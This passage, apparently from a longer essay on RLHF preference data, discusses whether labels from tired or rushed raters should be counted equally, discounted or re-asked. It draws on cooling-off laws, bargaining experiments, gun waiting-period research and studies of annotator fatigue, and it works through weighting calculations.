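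It is best to treat the preference as conditional on the rater's state. Thoma similarly argues that if a restaurant's decor changes how much people enjoy a meal, it belongs in the description of what they are choosing. The nurse's label would then record that the short answer is better for an exhausted reader, even if the long answer is better for a rested one. A reward model can learn this if the prompt reveals the reader's state, for example if the nurse writes that she has just finished a night shift.

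Often the prompt reveals nothing. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) introduced the term "hidden context" for influences on a label that are missing from the data. Its method predicts a range of possible scores for each answer, while an ordinary reward model predicts one. For the nurse's question, a wide range would show the developer that people value the short answer very differently, but not who wants it or when. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) objects that this method averages over the hidden context separately for each answer, and so ignores that many labels come from the same rater. Knowing the rater's identity wouldn't be enough here either, because the nurse is the same person on both days.

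### Matching raters to users

The nurse example supports including tired people's judgements, but not necessarily counting every label equally. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) compares building a preference dataset to conducting a survey. It advises developers to define the population they want to represent, recruit raters to match it, and correct any remaining imbalance with weights. The paper is concerned with raters' backgrounds, but the same method works for temporary states such as tiredness. If exhausted people account for 30% of conversations but only 10% of labels, each of their labels should count three times and each of the others about 0.78 times. So a developer who wants a representative dataset may have to give extra weight to labels from tired people.

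This argument only works if tired raters want what tired users want, and they may not. The nurse prefers a three-line answer because she can use it. A paid rater on the seventieth comparison of the day may prefer it because it is quicker to judge. Both give the same label, but only the nurse's is evidence of what exhausted users need. Feedback from users avoids this problem, although it is harder to interpret.

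### Disagreement as information

Research on text labelling also supports keeping conflicting judgements. People who label text, for example by marking comments as hateful or harmless, often disagree. Researchers traditionally treated this as error and kept the majority's answer. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) cites work from 2015 onwards for the opposing view that disagreement can be a meaningful signal. In 2022 Barbara Plank proposed the name "human label variation" for legitimate disagreement, as opposed to mistakes. Xu, Santosh and Plank now go further, arguing that datasets should preserve such variation for its own sake because it reflects the diversity of human values.

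Xu and colleagues report an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples. Fewer than a quarter of those disagreements appeared to be pure error. If a developer keeps only the majority's choice, a three-to-two split looks the same as a unanimous vote, and the model learns to be equally decisive in both cases. Xu and colleagues therefore want developers to publish each rater's labels, as HelpSteer2's developers have since done.

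By 2026 this approach had become an active research field with its own methods and competitions. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes systems that model each labeller separately or learn from several judgements of the same text. Researchers also score systems on how well they predict the spread of human answers, including in the LeWiDi series of shared tasks. Preference data have changed more slowly. According to Xu and colleagues, the major public datasets either use one rater per example or merge several labels into one.

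This research only partly supports counting every label equally, because it mostly concerns differences between people. Two raters who disagree about a joke may have different values, whereas one rater who gives different answers on two evenings may have been in a different state, misread the joke or never had a view. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not assume in advance that variation is either signal or noise. Xu and colleagues class carelessness and misclicks as errors, which developers should reduce through better training, instructions and screen design. One way to tell signal from error is to ask people to explain their labels. The nurse could say why she wanted three lines, but someone who had clicked without reading would have no reason to give.

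### Raters who click at random

Neither argument for equal counting applies to labels from a rater so exhausted that they stop reading and click at random. Infante and colleagues defend choices in which people weigh things differently at different times, but this rater isn't weighing anything. The clicks don't represent tired users either, since an exhausted nurse who needs an answer doesn't choose one at random.

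A developer can delete random clicks without claiming that rested judgement is better, because a rater who clicks at random has made no judgement. A rested but bored rater could also click at random. Deleting every label from tired raters would be a crude fix, because if a fifth of those labels were random, the developer would lose four real judgements for every random click removed.

### Judging for oneself and judging for hire

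Infante and colleagues accept that the argument against purification is weaker when a question has a right answer. They give the example of energy companies that sell an identical product under complicated price plans. Consumers often fail to pick the cheapest plan, and it is reasonable to call this a mistake because price ranks the plans independently of what anyone thinks, whereas there is no such ranking for an apple and a Mars bar.

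A rater hired to say which of two answers contains fewer factual errors is in the same position as the energy customer. If raters make more errors when tired, their rested judgements are better evidence, and respect for their preferences is no reason to ignore this. But deleting the tired labels would waste information. Suppose a rested rater identifies the more accurate answer 90% of the time and a tired rater 75% of the time. If their errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand to be the more accurate one, the best weight for a label is the natural logarithm of the odds that it is right. Those odds are nine to one for the rested rater and three to one for the tired rater, which gives weights of 2.2 and 1.1, so the tired label should count half as much.

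If the rested rater picks A and the tired rater picks B, the chance that A is more accurate is 75%. Counting the labels equally would put that chance at 50%, and deleting the tired label would put it at 90%. A rater who clicks at random is right half the time, so the same formula gives that rater's label a weight of zero.

Other raters do jobs between these two extremes. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

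- **Extension.** Raters apply the developer's own standards to cases the developer has no time to judge. The developer can overrule them freely, so a tired label that departs from the instructions is simply wrong.
- **Evidence.** Raters help the developer find something out. If it is a fact, accuracy matters most. If it is what the public thinks, the developer needs a representative group, and disagreement within it is part of the answer.
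- **Authority.** Raters act as a small legislature whose decisions bind the developer. Coyne thinks this requires a random or representative group and the developer's consent to be bound, which developers seldom give explicitly.

The case for counting labels equally is strongest when raters represent the public, either because their labels are evidence of its views or because they have authority to decide for it. Even then, overruling a rater differs from overruling a consumer's lunch order, which interferes with the consumer's own life. A paid rater usually doesn't have to live with the answer they choose, so the main reason to respect their label is that it may show what other people want.

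In this respect a developer resembles a professional acting for a client. Infante and colleagues discuss a method for cases such as a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient whose survey answers contradict each other. They do not object to the doctor making the answers consistent enough to use, as long as nobody claims to have discovered the patient's true preferences. A developer who needs a single score for each response could likewise favour rested labels as a working rule. Thoma advises policy-makers who fill such gaps to do so openly and under democratic control.

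Many preference labels mix these roles, because a rater who picks the "better" answer may be judging its accuracy, length and tone together. Coyne recommends separating these questions and handling each appropriately. A rater who prefers the three-line answer late in a shift may be an unreliable judge of whether it is correct but a good guide to what a tired person can take in. If the rater judged correctness and ease of understanding separately, the developer could halve the weight of the first judgment and count the second in full.

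## The case for asking again, and what cooling-off rules show

On this third view, developers should let raters who were tired, angry or rushed judge the same pair again, and accept the raters' own answers. They shouldn't discount the first label because of the rater's state, but they shouldn't treat it as final either. The person who chose B at the end of a long shift can look at the pair again after a night's sleep, so the developer may not have to decide which of the rater's two labels to trust.

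Cooling-off rules apply the same idea to shoppers, gun buyers and couples who want a divorce, by delaying a decision or giving people a fixed period to withdraw from it. Governments have used these rules for decades, so there is a good deal of evidence on what people do with time to reconsider. It comes from consumer law, bargaining experiments and public health rather than preference labelling.

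### How re-asking would work

A developer could give raters a second chance by repeating some comparisons or by letting raters revise their labels. To repeat comparisons, the developer shows a sample of them to the same raters a few days later, with the earlier choices hidden and the two answers in swapped positions. To allow revisions, the developer lets raters reopen any recent label for a fixed period and change it without giving a reason. Revisions cost almost nothing, whereas repeats take up paid time, but revisions rely on raters to remember which labels they doubt.

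Either way, the developer needs a rule for labels that change. The obvious rule is to let the second label replace the first, but this helps only if the rater gave the second one in better conditions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters repeated their earlier choice 68% of the time. Suppose that raters have a settled preference on every pair, that each label matches it with probability p, and that errors on different occasions are independent. Two labels then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

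p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

If each label is right with probability p = 0.8, replacing the first label with the second gains nothing. But if the developer asks a third time whenever the first two labels conflict, and goes with the majority, the result is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about 90%.

The calculation fails if the rater has no settled preference, which is how Ghafouri and colleagues explained most of the unstable scores they examined. Asking a third time then breaks the tie at random. It would be better to keep both labels at half weight, so that the reward model scores the two answers equally.

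### The legal rules

*Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) distinguishes mandatory waiting periods, which delay acting on a choice, from rights to cancel a contract after signing it. Several US states make gun buyers wait. Many jurisdictions impose waiting periods before abortion, sterilisation, marriage, divorce or adoption. For most purchases, lawmakers have preferred to give buyers a right to cancel.

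*Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) traces American cooling-off rules to a 1964 English law on hire purchase, where a customer pays for goods in instalments. The committee that proposed the law admitted that limiting adults' freedom to make a bargain on the spot was "novel and not inherently attractive". Michigan followed in 1965. When Congress wrote its 1968 law on consumer lending, the House voted to make lenders disclose their terms three days before a loan secured on the borrower's home. House and Senate negotiators changed this to a right to cancel within three days afterwards, and did not explain the change in their report.

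The best-known American cooling-off rule, set by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, covers door-to-door sales. A buyer can cancel for a full refund until midnight on the third business day after the sale (FTC, 2019). The seller must give the buyer two copies of a cancellation form and write the contract in the language used in the sales pitch. Sales under $25 in the buyer's home are exempt, as are sales under $130 at temporary locations such as a rented hall.

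Whether the FTC's *Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* applies depends on where the sale happens. It defines a door-to-door sale as one in which the seller solicits the buyer in person and the buyer agrees somewhere other than the seller's place of business. The rule applies even if the buyer invited the seller and the seller wasn't pushy, so a calm buyer who thought it over for a week has the same right to cancel as a flustered one.

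The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) goes further by letting consumers withdraw within 14 days, without giving a reason, from a contract made at a distance (for example, online) or away from the trader's premises. For goods, the period starts when the buyer receives them, according to the Chartered Trading Standards Institute, a British professional body. If the seller did not clearly explain the right to withdraw, the buyer has up to a year longer.

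### Why people might choose differently later

Supporters of the early American rules worried mainly about high-pressure selling. A customer at home can't walk away from a salesperson as she could in a shop, and she may feel she should be polite to a guest. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria*, a review by an Australian state agency, lists short-sighted or emotional decisions and missing information as further reasons for such rules.

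Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003) gave a more general economic case in *Regulation for Conservatives*. They defend "asymmetric paternalism", meaning rules that greatly help people who would otherwise make a mistake and cost everyone else little. Their test is whether

qB − (1 − q)C − I + ΔΠ > 0

where q is the share of people who would make the mistake, B is what the rule saves each of them, C is what it costs each of the others, I is the cost of running it, and ΔΠ is the change in firms' profits. If 5% of buyers would make a $400 mistake and a delay costs each other buyer $5, the rule gains $20 per buyer and loses $4.75, before administration and profits. It passes easily, although 95% of the people it covers get nothing from it.

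George Loewenstein, one of the paper's authors, also studied why a person in one emotional state misjudges what they will want in another. He called this the hot-cold empathy gap. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) put it into a formula in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*:

predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state

If α is 0, people predict their future tastes perfectly, and if it is 1, they assume they will always feel as they do now. Suppose a vacuum cleaner seems worth $300 during a lively demonstration but $100 on an ordinary day. With an α of 0.5, the customer expects it to be worth $200, so buys it for $150 and later regrets it. The office workers who, when hungry, chose less healthy snacks for the following week fit the same pattern.

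A paid rater has to predict what another person will want, and can make the same error. An exhausted rater may assume that every reader wants a three-line answer, while a rested rater may underestimate how much a nurse coming off a night shift needs a short one. Loewenstein's work is therefore a reason to consult people in more than one state, but it doesn't show that people always predict better when calm.

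### How often buyers change their minds

Few buyers use their right to cancel. In 2010 Sovern's assistants telephoned 1,875 American businesses, mostly home improvement contractors. Of the 200 that agreed to answer questions, 155 said they gave customers written notice of the right. Among these, 35% reported that buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% put the rate below 1%. Only 3% reported a rate of 10% or more. These figures are sellers' estimates, and nine in ten of the businesses called didn't take part.

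Two surveys that the FTC sponsored in 1981 suggest that consumers rarely used the door-to-door rule. One survey of more than 1,400 consumers found nobody who had used it. In the other, executives of direct-selling companies estimated that customers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days.

Most buyers may have been content. Very few consumers in the 1981 survey were unhappy before the three days ran out, perhaps because 82% had not yet received what they ordered. Sellers may also behave better because customers can cancel. Sovern raised this possibility in an interview with Marketplace (2024), though he allowed that the rules might do no good. If sellers did behave better, a low cancellation rate would be a sign that the rules were working.

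Buyers seem more likely to cancel when sellers remind them aloud that they can. Of the sellers who gave only written notice, 53% said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. Sovern did not assign sellers to either practice, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Some sellers deliberately avoided mentioning the right, and one explained that raising it might give a customer the idea of cancelling.

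This suggests that developers should be wary of relying on a right to revise. If raters used it as seldom as door-to-door customers did in 1981, they would change about 300 labels in 100,000. If the 32% reversal rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* held generally, the same raters would change about 32,000 when asked again. Labelling differs in many ways from buying from a door-to-door seller, but the two figures are so far apart that a developer who wants second judgements will have to ask for them.

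### Delay in bargaining experiments

Economists have tested the effect of delay with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Many people reject very unequal offers, apparently out of anger or a sense of fairness, even though accepting any offer above zero would leave them richer.

Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students play for €10. Half of the responders answered at once and then filled in a questionnaire. The other half saw the offer, filled in the questionnaire, and answered about ten minutes later. The delay raised the acceptance rate from 0% to 66% for offers of €1, and from 16% to 75% for offers of €2. The effect is large, but these percentages come from few people, because each version had only 42 responders and many of them received better offers.

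Those responders answered only once. *Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2008) came closer to asking again. In an online game with 1,250 participants, proposers offered either to split ten units evenly or to keep eight and give the responder two. Responders answered, then learned that they could change their answer. They received an email 24 hours later inviting them to return to the decision, and about 93% of those who had received the unequal offer did.

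| How the experimenters paid | Rejected the 8:2 offer at first | Rejected it after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| €1 in cash per unit | 40 of 94 (43%) | 37 of 94 (39%) |
| One lottery ticket per unit, with prizes of €500 | 31 of 112 (28%) | 23 of 112 (21%) |

A lottery ticket was worth €1 on average, but the large prizes made the stakes feel higher. The fall in rejections was statistically significant only in the lottery version. When responders played for a couple of euros in cash, a day to cool off barely changed the rejection rate.

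A ten-minute delay before answering thus had a much larger effect than a 24-hour chance to revise. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including setting and offer size, but one plausible reason is that Grimm and Mengel's responders had not yet committed to an answer. If so, a developer would do better to wait until the rater has rested before asking for a comparison than to collect a label and invite a correction.

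Later work complicates the idea that delay works by calming people down. Neo, Yu and colleagues (2013), in *The effects of time delay in reciprocity games*, also found that people rejected fewer ultimatum game offers after a delay. They found no effect in an investment game, in which the second player decides how much to give back to someone who entrusted them with money. People in the ultimatum game reported more satisfaction after a delay, but more satisfied people were more likely to reject the offer.

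None of these experiments shows that the later choice is better. Accepting earns more money, but a person who gives up €1 to punish a greedy proposer may stand by that decision. Grimm and Mengel ask what immediate choices reflect if delayed ones reveal true preferences, and suggest that economists may have to rethink how preferences form.

### Waiting periods for handguns

Deaths are a clearer measure of harm than regret is. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths*, compared American states as their laws changed between 1970 and 2014. They estimate that making buyers wait for a handgun reduced gun homicides by roughly 17%. They found a very similar result when they studied a 1994 federal law that temporarily imposed a waiting period on some states, which had not chosen the timing themselves. MinnPost's *Study finds that waiting periods for gun purchases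 save lives* (2017) reports their estimate that existing laws prevent about 750 gun homicides a year, and that extending them to every state would prevent 910 more. Luca and colleagues also estimate that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by up to 11%.

Later research supports the direction of the effect, though its size varies. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* summarises a 2025 study by Arnold and Priestley, who found that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by about 5% and all suicides by 2%. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without such a law, as one would expect if some people who live closer avoid the wait by buying a gun across the border. The research organisation RAND reviews the whole field, and its *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) finds moderate evidence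 that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides. The final scheduled edition (RAND, January 2026) draws on 207 studies, but one of the review's leaders says that many areas still lack rigorous research.

It is less clear why the laws work. Pacific Standard's *New Evidence Shows Waiting Periods for Gun Purchases Can Save Lives* notes that most researchers credit the time to rethink, but that a delay may also let the opportunity for a crime pass. If so, the law works by keeping the gun out of reach at the critical moment, even though the buyer hasn't changed their mind. Delaying a label has no equivalent benefit, so asking again can improve training data only if raters judge better the second time or if another answer helps average out their errors.

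### People who have already decided

A waiting period also delays people who have thought carefully and won't change their minds. Critics of waiting periods for abortion make this objection most forcefully. Where the law requires in-person counselling before the wait begins, a woman who is certain of her decision must travel to the clinic twice, and may have to arrange time off work and childcare both times. Lindo and Pineda-Torres (2021) studied such a law in Tennessee, with a 48-hour wait, and found that it raised the share of abortions in the second trimester by more than half. Opponents of gun waiting periods raise a similar objection about people who want a weapon immediately to protect themselves from a violent former partner.

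In Camerer and colleagues' terms, C is large for these people, so the rule may fail the test even if it helps those who are unsure. For a rater, C is a few minutes of repeated work. Raters would probably give the same answer in two-thirds of repeats, which may be tedious but does no harm if the developer pays for the time. The objection applies again if the developer withholds payment until the second answer, or counts a changed label against the rater.

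### Where the comparison holds

Re-asking shares some features of cooling-off rules and lacks others.

| Feature | Cooling-off rule | Re-asking a rater |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A kind of transaction, such as a sale at home | A random draw, or a kind of session, such as the end of a long shift |
| Who makes the final choice | The same buyer | The same rater |
| Reason needed for a change | None | None |
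| Who bears the loss from a bad choice | Mostly the buyer | Mostly the model's users |
| What a single decision can cost | Hundreds of dollars, or a life | Almost nothing |

Asking again avoids a problem with discounting. A developer who discounts a label has to establish that the rater was in a bad state and that the state distorted the judgement. The FTC's cooling-off rule gave the same right to cancel to every buyer in a setting where pressure is common, so the FTC did not have to show that any particular buyer was under pressure. A developer could likewise ask raters to repeat their judgements from the last hour of every long shift, without monitoring anyone's mood or overruling anyone's opinion.

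The comparison is weakest on stakes. Lawmakers interfere with a purchase or a gun sale because a single bad decision can be ruinous, while one label among 100,000 hardly changes the model. Labels do damage only when many of them share a bias, and a developer can address that by asking again about a sample, whereas a consumer law has to protect each buyer. People also reconsider less seriously when little is at stake. A rater who loses nothing by a wrong label resembles the players who earned a couple of euros in cash, most of whom stayed with their first decision.

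A further problem with asking again is that people remember their first answer. In *The enduring impact of transient emotions on decision making*, Andrade and Ariely made some students angry with a film clip and put others in a good mood with a comedy. In an ultimatum game straight afterwards, 73% of the angry students rejected an offer of $2.50 out of $10, compared with 40% of the happy ones. After a 20-minute task, the two groups no longer differed in anger or happiness, but they still made different decisions. When the students became the proposers in a second game, those who had been angry asked to keep $5.80 on average, while the others asked for $6.50. Andrade and Ariely suggest that people looked back at what they had done, concluded that they cared about fairness, and acted accordingly.

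Pocheptsova and Novemsky (2010), in *When Do Incidental Mood Effects Last*, found that a passing mood affected people's later judgements of something only if they had been prompted to evaluate it while in that mood. Asking a rater for a label prompts such an evaluation. A rater who picks response B in a bad mood on Monday evening may pick it again on Thursday because of that first choice, even if the mood has passed.

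Labels can look more accurate than they are if raters remember their earlier choices. Suppose a rater's labels are right 80% of the time, and the rater would repeat 68% of them if judging afresh. If the rater remembers half of the pairs and repeats those choices, agreement rises to 84%. A developer who assumed independent errors would then infer that 91% of the labels were right, instead of 80%. Leaving a longer gap between the two judgements would help, as would mixing the repeats with new comparisons.

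A rater may also be in no better state the second time. Someone who was tired on Monday may be bored or hurried on Thursday. Calmer judgement isn't always more consistent, either. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Lee, Amir and Ariely, 2009) reports five experiments in which people chose between pairs of products, and their choices were more consistent when they relied more on their emotional reactions. Consistent choices may still be wrong, and a feeling about a product differs from anger about something else, but the result is a reason not to assume that calm reflection always brings people closer to what they want.

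Asking ordinary users again is even harder. An anonymous visitor may never come back, and one who does may no longer have the problem they wanted help with. Even if a user gives different feedback the second time, it may only be because their needs have changed, as with the nurse on her day off.

### The cost of re-asking 5% of labels

Suppose a developer has 100,000 preference labels and each comparison takes three minutes. Re-asking 5% of them means 5,000 more comparisons, or 250 hours of work. Raters for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* earned $28 to $90 an hour, so this would cost $7,000 to $22,500. At the same rates, the original labels took 5,000 hours and cost $140,000 to $450,000. If 32% of the repeated labels change and the developer asks a third time about those, the extra 1,600 comparisons add 80 hours. The total is then 330 hours and $9,240 to $29,700, or 6.6%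 of the original wage bill. That percentage does not depend on the three-minute assumption. Keeping the same raters available for several days would add to the cost.

The benefit depends on which labels the developer repeats. If the developer repeats a random 5% and labels are right 80% of the time, majority voting raises accuracy on those 5,000 pairs to about 90%. That corrects about 480 labels and raises accuracy across the whole dataset from 80% to 80.5%. Annotators could make 6,600 new comparisons in the same 330 hours, which might well be more useful. Repeating a random sample is mainly useful for measuring how unstable the labels are.

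Asking again only about close calls would not help much. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters repeated their "slightly better" labels 58.6% of the time. By the same calculation, those labels are right about 71% of the time, and majority voting raises this to 79%. The gain is a little smaller than for a random sample, and more of the pairs need a third answer.

Re-asking corrects more errors for the same work if the developer can find a type of session in which raters judge clearly worse. Suppose labels from the last hour of a long shift are right 70% of the time and labels from rested raters 90%. Replacing 5,000 late labels with rested ones would take 250 hours and correct a net 1,000 labels, without any third answers. If late labels are as accurate as the others, replacing them would bring no net improvement.

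## Does tiredness change what raters prefer?

Asking raters again is most useful if their judgment is clearly worse at the end of a long shift. Nobody has measured whether this happens when raters compare chatbot answers. The closest evidence comes from people who label tweets and images, choose between options in surveys, or decide cases in courts and clinics.

### Errors, shortcuts and changes of taste

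Tiredness could affect a label in three ways. A rater may make more random errors, such as misreading an answer or clicking the wrong button. A rater may also take shortcuts, picking the longer answer, the one on the left, or whatever they usually pick. Or the rater may read both answers properly but prefer a different one than they would when rested, like the nurse who has no energy for a full page.

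These effects can look identical in summary data. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B when rested, and each rater gives the same answer every time. The table shows what could happen when they are tired.

| Effect of tiredness | Choose A when it is on the left | Choose A when it is on the right | Give the same answer again while tired, with positions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 100% |
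| A fifth of clicks are random | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| A fifth of clicks go to the left-hand answer | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| Six raters in every 100 come to prefer B | 74% | 74% | 100% |

If each answer appears on the left half the time, A's overall share falls from 80% to 74% in all three tired cases. Comparing A's share when it is on the left with its share when it is on the right reveals a habit of picking the left answer. Asking the same tired raters again distinguishes random clicks from a new preference.

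Length is harder to test because a developer can't swap it between two answers. A tired rater who picks the shorter answer may prefer brevity or may not want to read the longer one. To find out which, a developer could put a serious factual error in some of the short answers. Raters who had read both answers would tend to reject the ones with errors, while raters who chose by length would not.

### Labels from late in a session

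The most detailed evidence of drift comes from hate-speech labelling. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues recruited 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets as hateful, offensive, both or neither. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets in one of five randomly assigned layouts.

In two of the layouts, people answered one question about all their tweets, then went through the same tweets again to answer the other. They called 59.0% of tweets offensive when that question came first and 54.4% when it came second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%. Models trained to detect offensive language also scored worse against the labels from the second pass, and Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as a possible reason. They found no matching effect for hate speech. Tiredness wasn't the only difference between the passes, since people on the second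 had already judged every tweet on a related question.

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same data to see whether a tweet's position in the sequence affected how it was labelled. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hateful, and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive. The decline was statistically significant in five of the ten combinations of layout and question, and none showed a significant increase. Beck and colleagues think fatigue or boredom may be the main cause, but say they cannot test this with their data.

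The decline is also less certain than the reported margins of error suggest. All 15 people who labelled a given tweet saw it at the same position, so if more of the offensive tweets came early by chance, every labeller's results would show a decline. The reported margins match a calculation that treats all 44,550 labels as independent. If labels of the same tweet have a correlation of, say, 0.4, the true margins are about 2.6 times as wide. The decline for offensive language would then be barely distinguishable from chance, and the decline for hate speech would be indistinguishable from it.

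Even taken at face value, the drift is smaller than the effect of screen design. The share of tweets labelled hateful ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across the five screen layouts.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports a much steeper decline. Three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, over about ten weeks. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students also gave increasingly long runs of the same label, which Abdulmumin and colleagues took as a sign that they were labelling without much thought.

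The average run grew from about 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. But randomly shuffling the dataset's final labels would produce an average run of about 1.6, so a change in the mix of tweets could account for some of the increase. Agreement depended much more on how far apart in time the students labelled a tweet. It was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first from the last. In the final batch the average gap was over 20 days, because coursework and end-of-semester preparation delayed the labelling. The students may have been tired, but their standards may also have diverged, and those who labelled a tweet in the same minute may have been working side by side.

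### Learning and carry-over

A rater on the fiftieth comparison is more tired than on the first, but also more practised and probably more bored. Practice should make judgements more consistent and tiredness should make them less so, so consistency could stay the same over a session even if both have an effect. Boredom is harder to separate from tiredness because both make people less careful. Changing the task might help separate them, since it could relieve boredom without giving the rater any rest.

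Earlier items also affect how people judge later ones. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) studied workers who scored machine translations in sets of 100. Translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a poor one. Averaging 15 workers' scores only reduced the gap to 0.12, because they had all seen the translations in the same order. In two tasks with only two possible answers, the effect was reversed, and workers were less likely to repeat their previous answer.

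Among reliable workers, this carry-over shrank as the work went on. If tiredness caused it, it should have grown. A one-point difference in the previous score moved the next score by 0.044 points in the first third of a set and by 0.015 in the last third. Mathur and colleagues think the workers were learning to use the scale. Workers whose scores had failed quality checks showed no such improvement. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker the items in a separate random order, which turns a shared bias into noise that averages out.

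### Workers who repeat a task for months

The largest study of labelling quality over time found almost no decline. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed about nine million contributions from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. It followed people who had completed at least 100 tasks of one kind.

| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
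|---|---|---|
| Describing part of an image | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about an image | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking other workers' answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Workers also became about 25% faster at checking answers. In a separate experiment, Hata and colleagues required some workers to pass 96% of hidden test questions and others only 70%. Accuracy was about 94% in both groups, so the workers were not just doing the minimum needed to get paid. Most workers who knew they had fallen below the higher threshold stopped.

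These results count against the idea that repetitive work steadily wears down quality, but they are weaker evidence about a single long shift. Hata and colleagues measured each worker's progress over weeks or months, so any daily decline that workers recovered from overnight would average out. The workers could also stop whenever they liked. Hata and colleagues contrast this with research on US Air Force personnel, whose performance kept deteriorating during long compulsory shifts. Raters who work fixed hours may be more like the Air Force personnel than these workers.

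Workers can also take shortcuts that accuracy scores don't detect. About 7% of the workers who described images drifted into stock phrases that fit almost any picture. Their descriptions were true, so other workers marked them as correct. A preference rater with a habit, such as always choosing the answer with bullet points, would be even harder to catch, because most pairs have no correct answer to check against.

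### Judgements of taste

Only a few labelling studies concern judgements with no right answer. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two researchers read 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers and marked the ones that annoyed them. In each of two batches, 40 early items reappeared later without warning. One researcher gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeated items, and the other to 67. The share that one of them marked annoying stayed flat within a batch but jumped between days. One also reported that labelling had changed what they noticed, which would alter even a fully rested person's labels.

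The study had only two readers, both of them its authors, so the result is weak evidence about raters in general. It does roughly indicate how often people contradict themselves within a single batch. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* contradicted themselves in 32% of cases after three days. A study of fatigue has to show that late labels change more often than this.

Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, studied preference labelling directly, using videos of a robot arm moving cans. Twelve people each compared 36 pairs, which took about 15 minutes on average, and then reported trouble keeping their focus. Lyu and colleagues concluded that mental fatigue could lower the quality of labels. However, the interviewers had also asked participants to imagine labelling more pairs, so the finding rests partly on what people expected to happen.

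Lyu and colleagues then had 42 people label 105 pairs each, on either an ordinary screen or a new one that highlighted differences, chose the order of the pairs and monitored attention. Those who used the new screen labelled more consistently and took longer. Because the new screen changed several things at once, the trial doesn't show that less fatigue was the reason.

Economists have more experience with this kind of judgement from choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between invented options, such as two jobs with different pay and hours. A statistical model estimates how much each feature matters to them and how random their choices are, so it can separate errors from a change of taste. *Valuing informal carers' quality of life using best-worst scaling* explains the usual test, which compares early and late choices and treats a fall in consistency as a sign of fatigue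 and a rise as a sign of learning.

The results are mixed:

- *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* found that choices became more random towards the end, which suggests fatigue. There was also weak evidence that the preferences themselves had changed.
- *How Much Credence Does It Take?*, a survey of Swedish beef buyers, gave each person 22 choices. It cites work by Hess, Hensher and Daly, who looked for fatigue in five earlier datasets and found none.
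- In *Balancing the rota*, nurses made 12 choices between shift patterns. Their dislike of losing whole weekends grew as they went on, while their views on pay and night work stayed fairly stable. The analysts could not tell whether the nurses were tired, had worked out what they wanted, or were answering strategically.

The nurses' answers are the closest evidence of a change in preference, and they show why position in a session isn't enough to identify one. If raters came to prefer shorter answers during a session, they might be getting tired, or they might have learned that long answers often contain padding, in which case their later labels would be better.

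### Parole judges

The best-known evidence that tired people decide differently comes from Israeli parole hearings. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) found that judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and that the rate recovered after a food break. They suggested that judges who had made many decisions chose the easiest option, leaving the prisoner in jail. This idea is known as decision fatigue.

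The result depends on cases being heard in an order unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied in the same year that prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, tended to come last in a session. Andreas Glöckner later showed by simulation that sensible planning could produce much of the pattern. Granting parole takes longer than refusing it, so a judge who avoids starting long cases just before a break will mostly hear likely refusals then.

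According to Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, critics of the original study of parole hearings have mainly argued that it overestimated the effect of fatigue. An unpublished follow-up found a weaker effect, and later studies of judges have had mixed results. The parole study is therefore a poor reason to expect tiredness to greatly change what raters prefer.

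### Doctors and nurses

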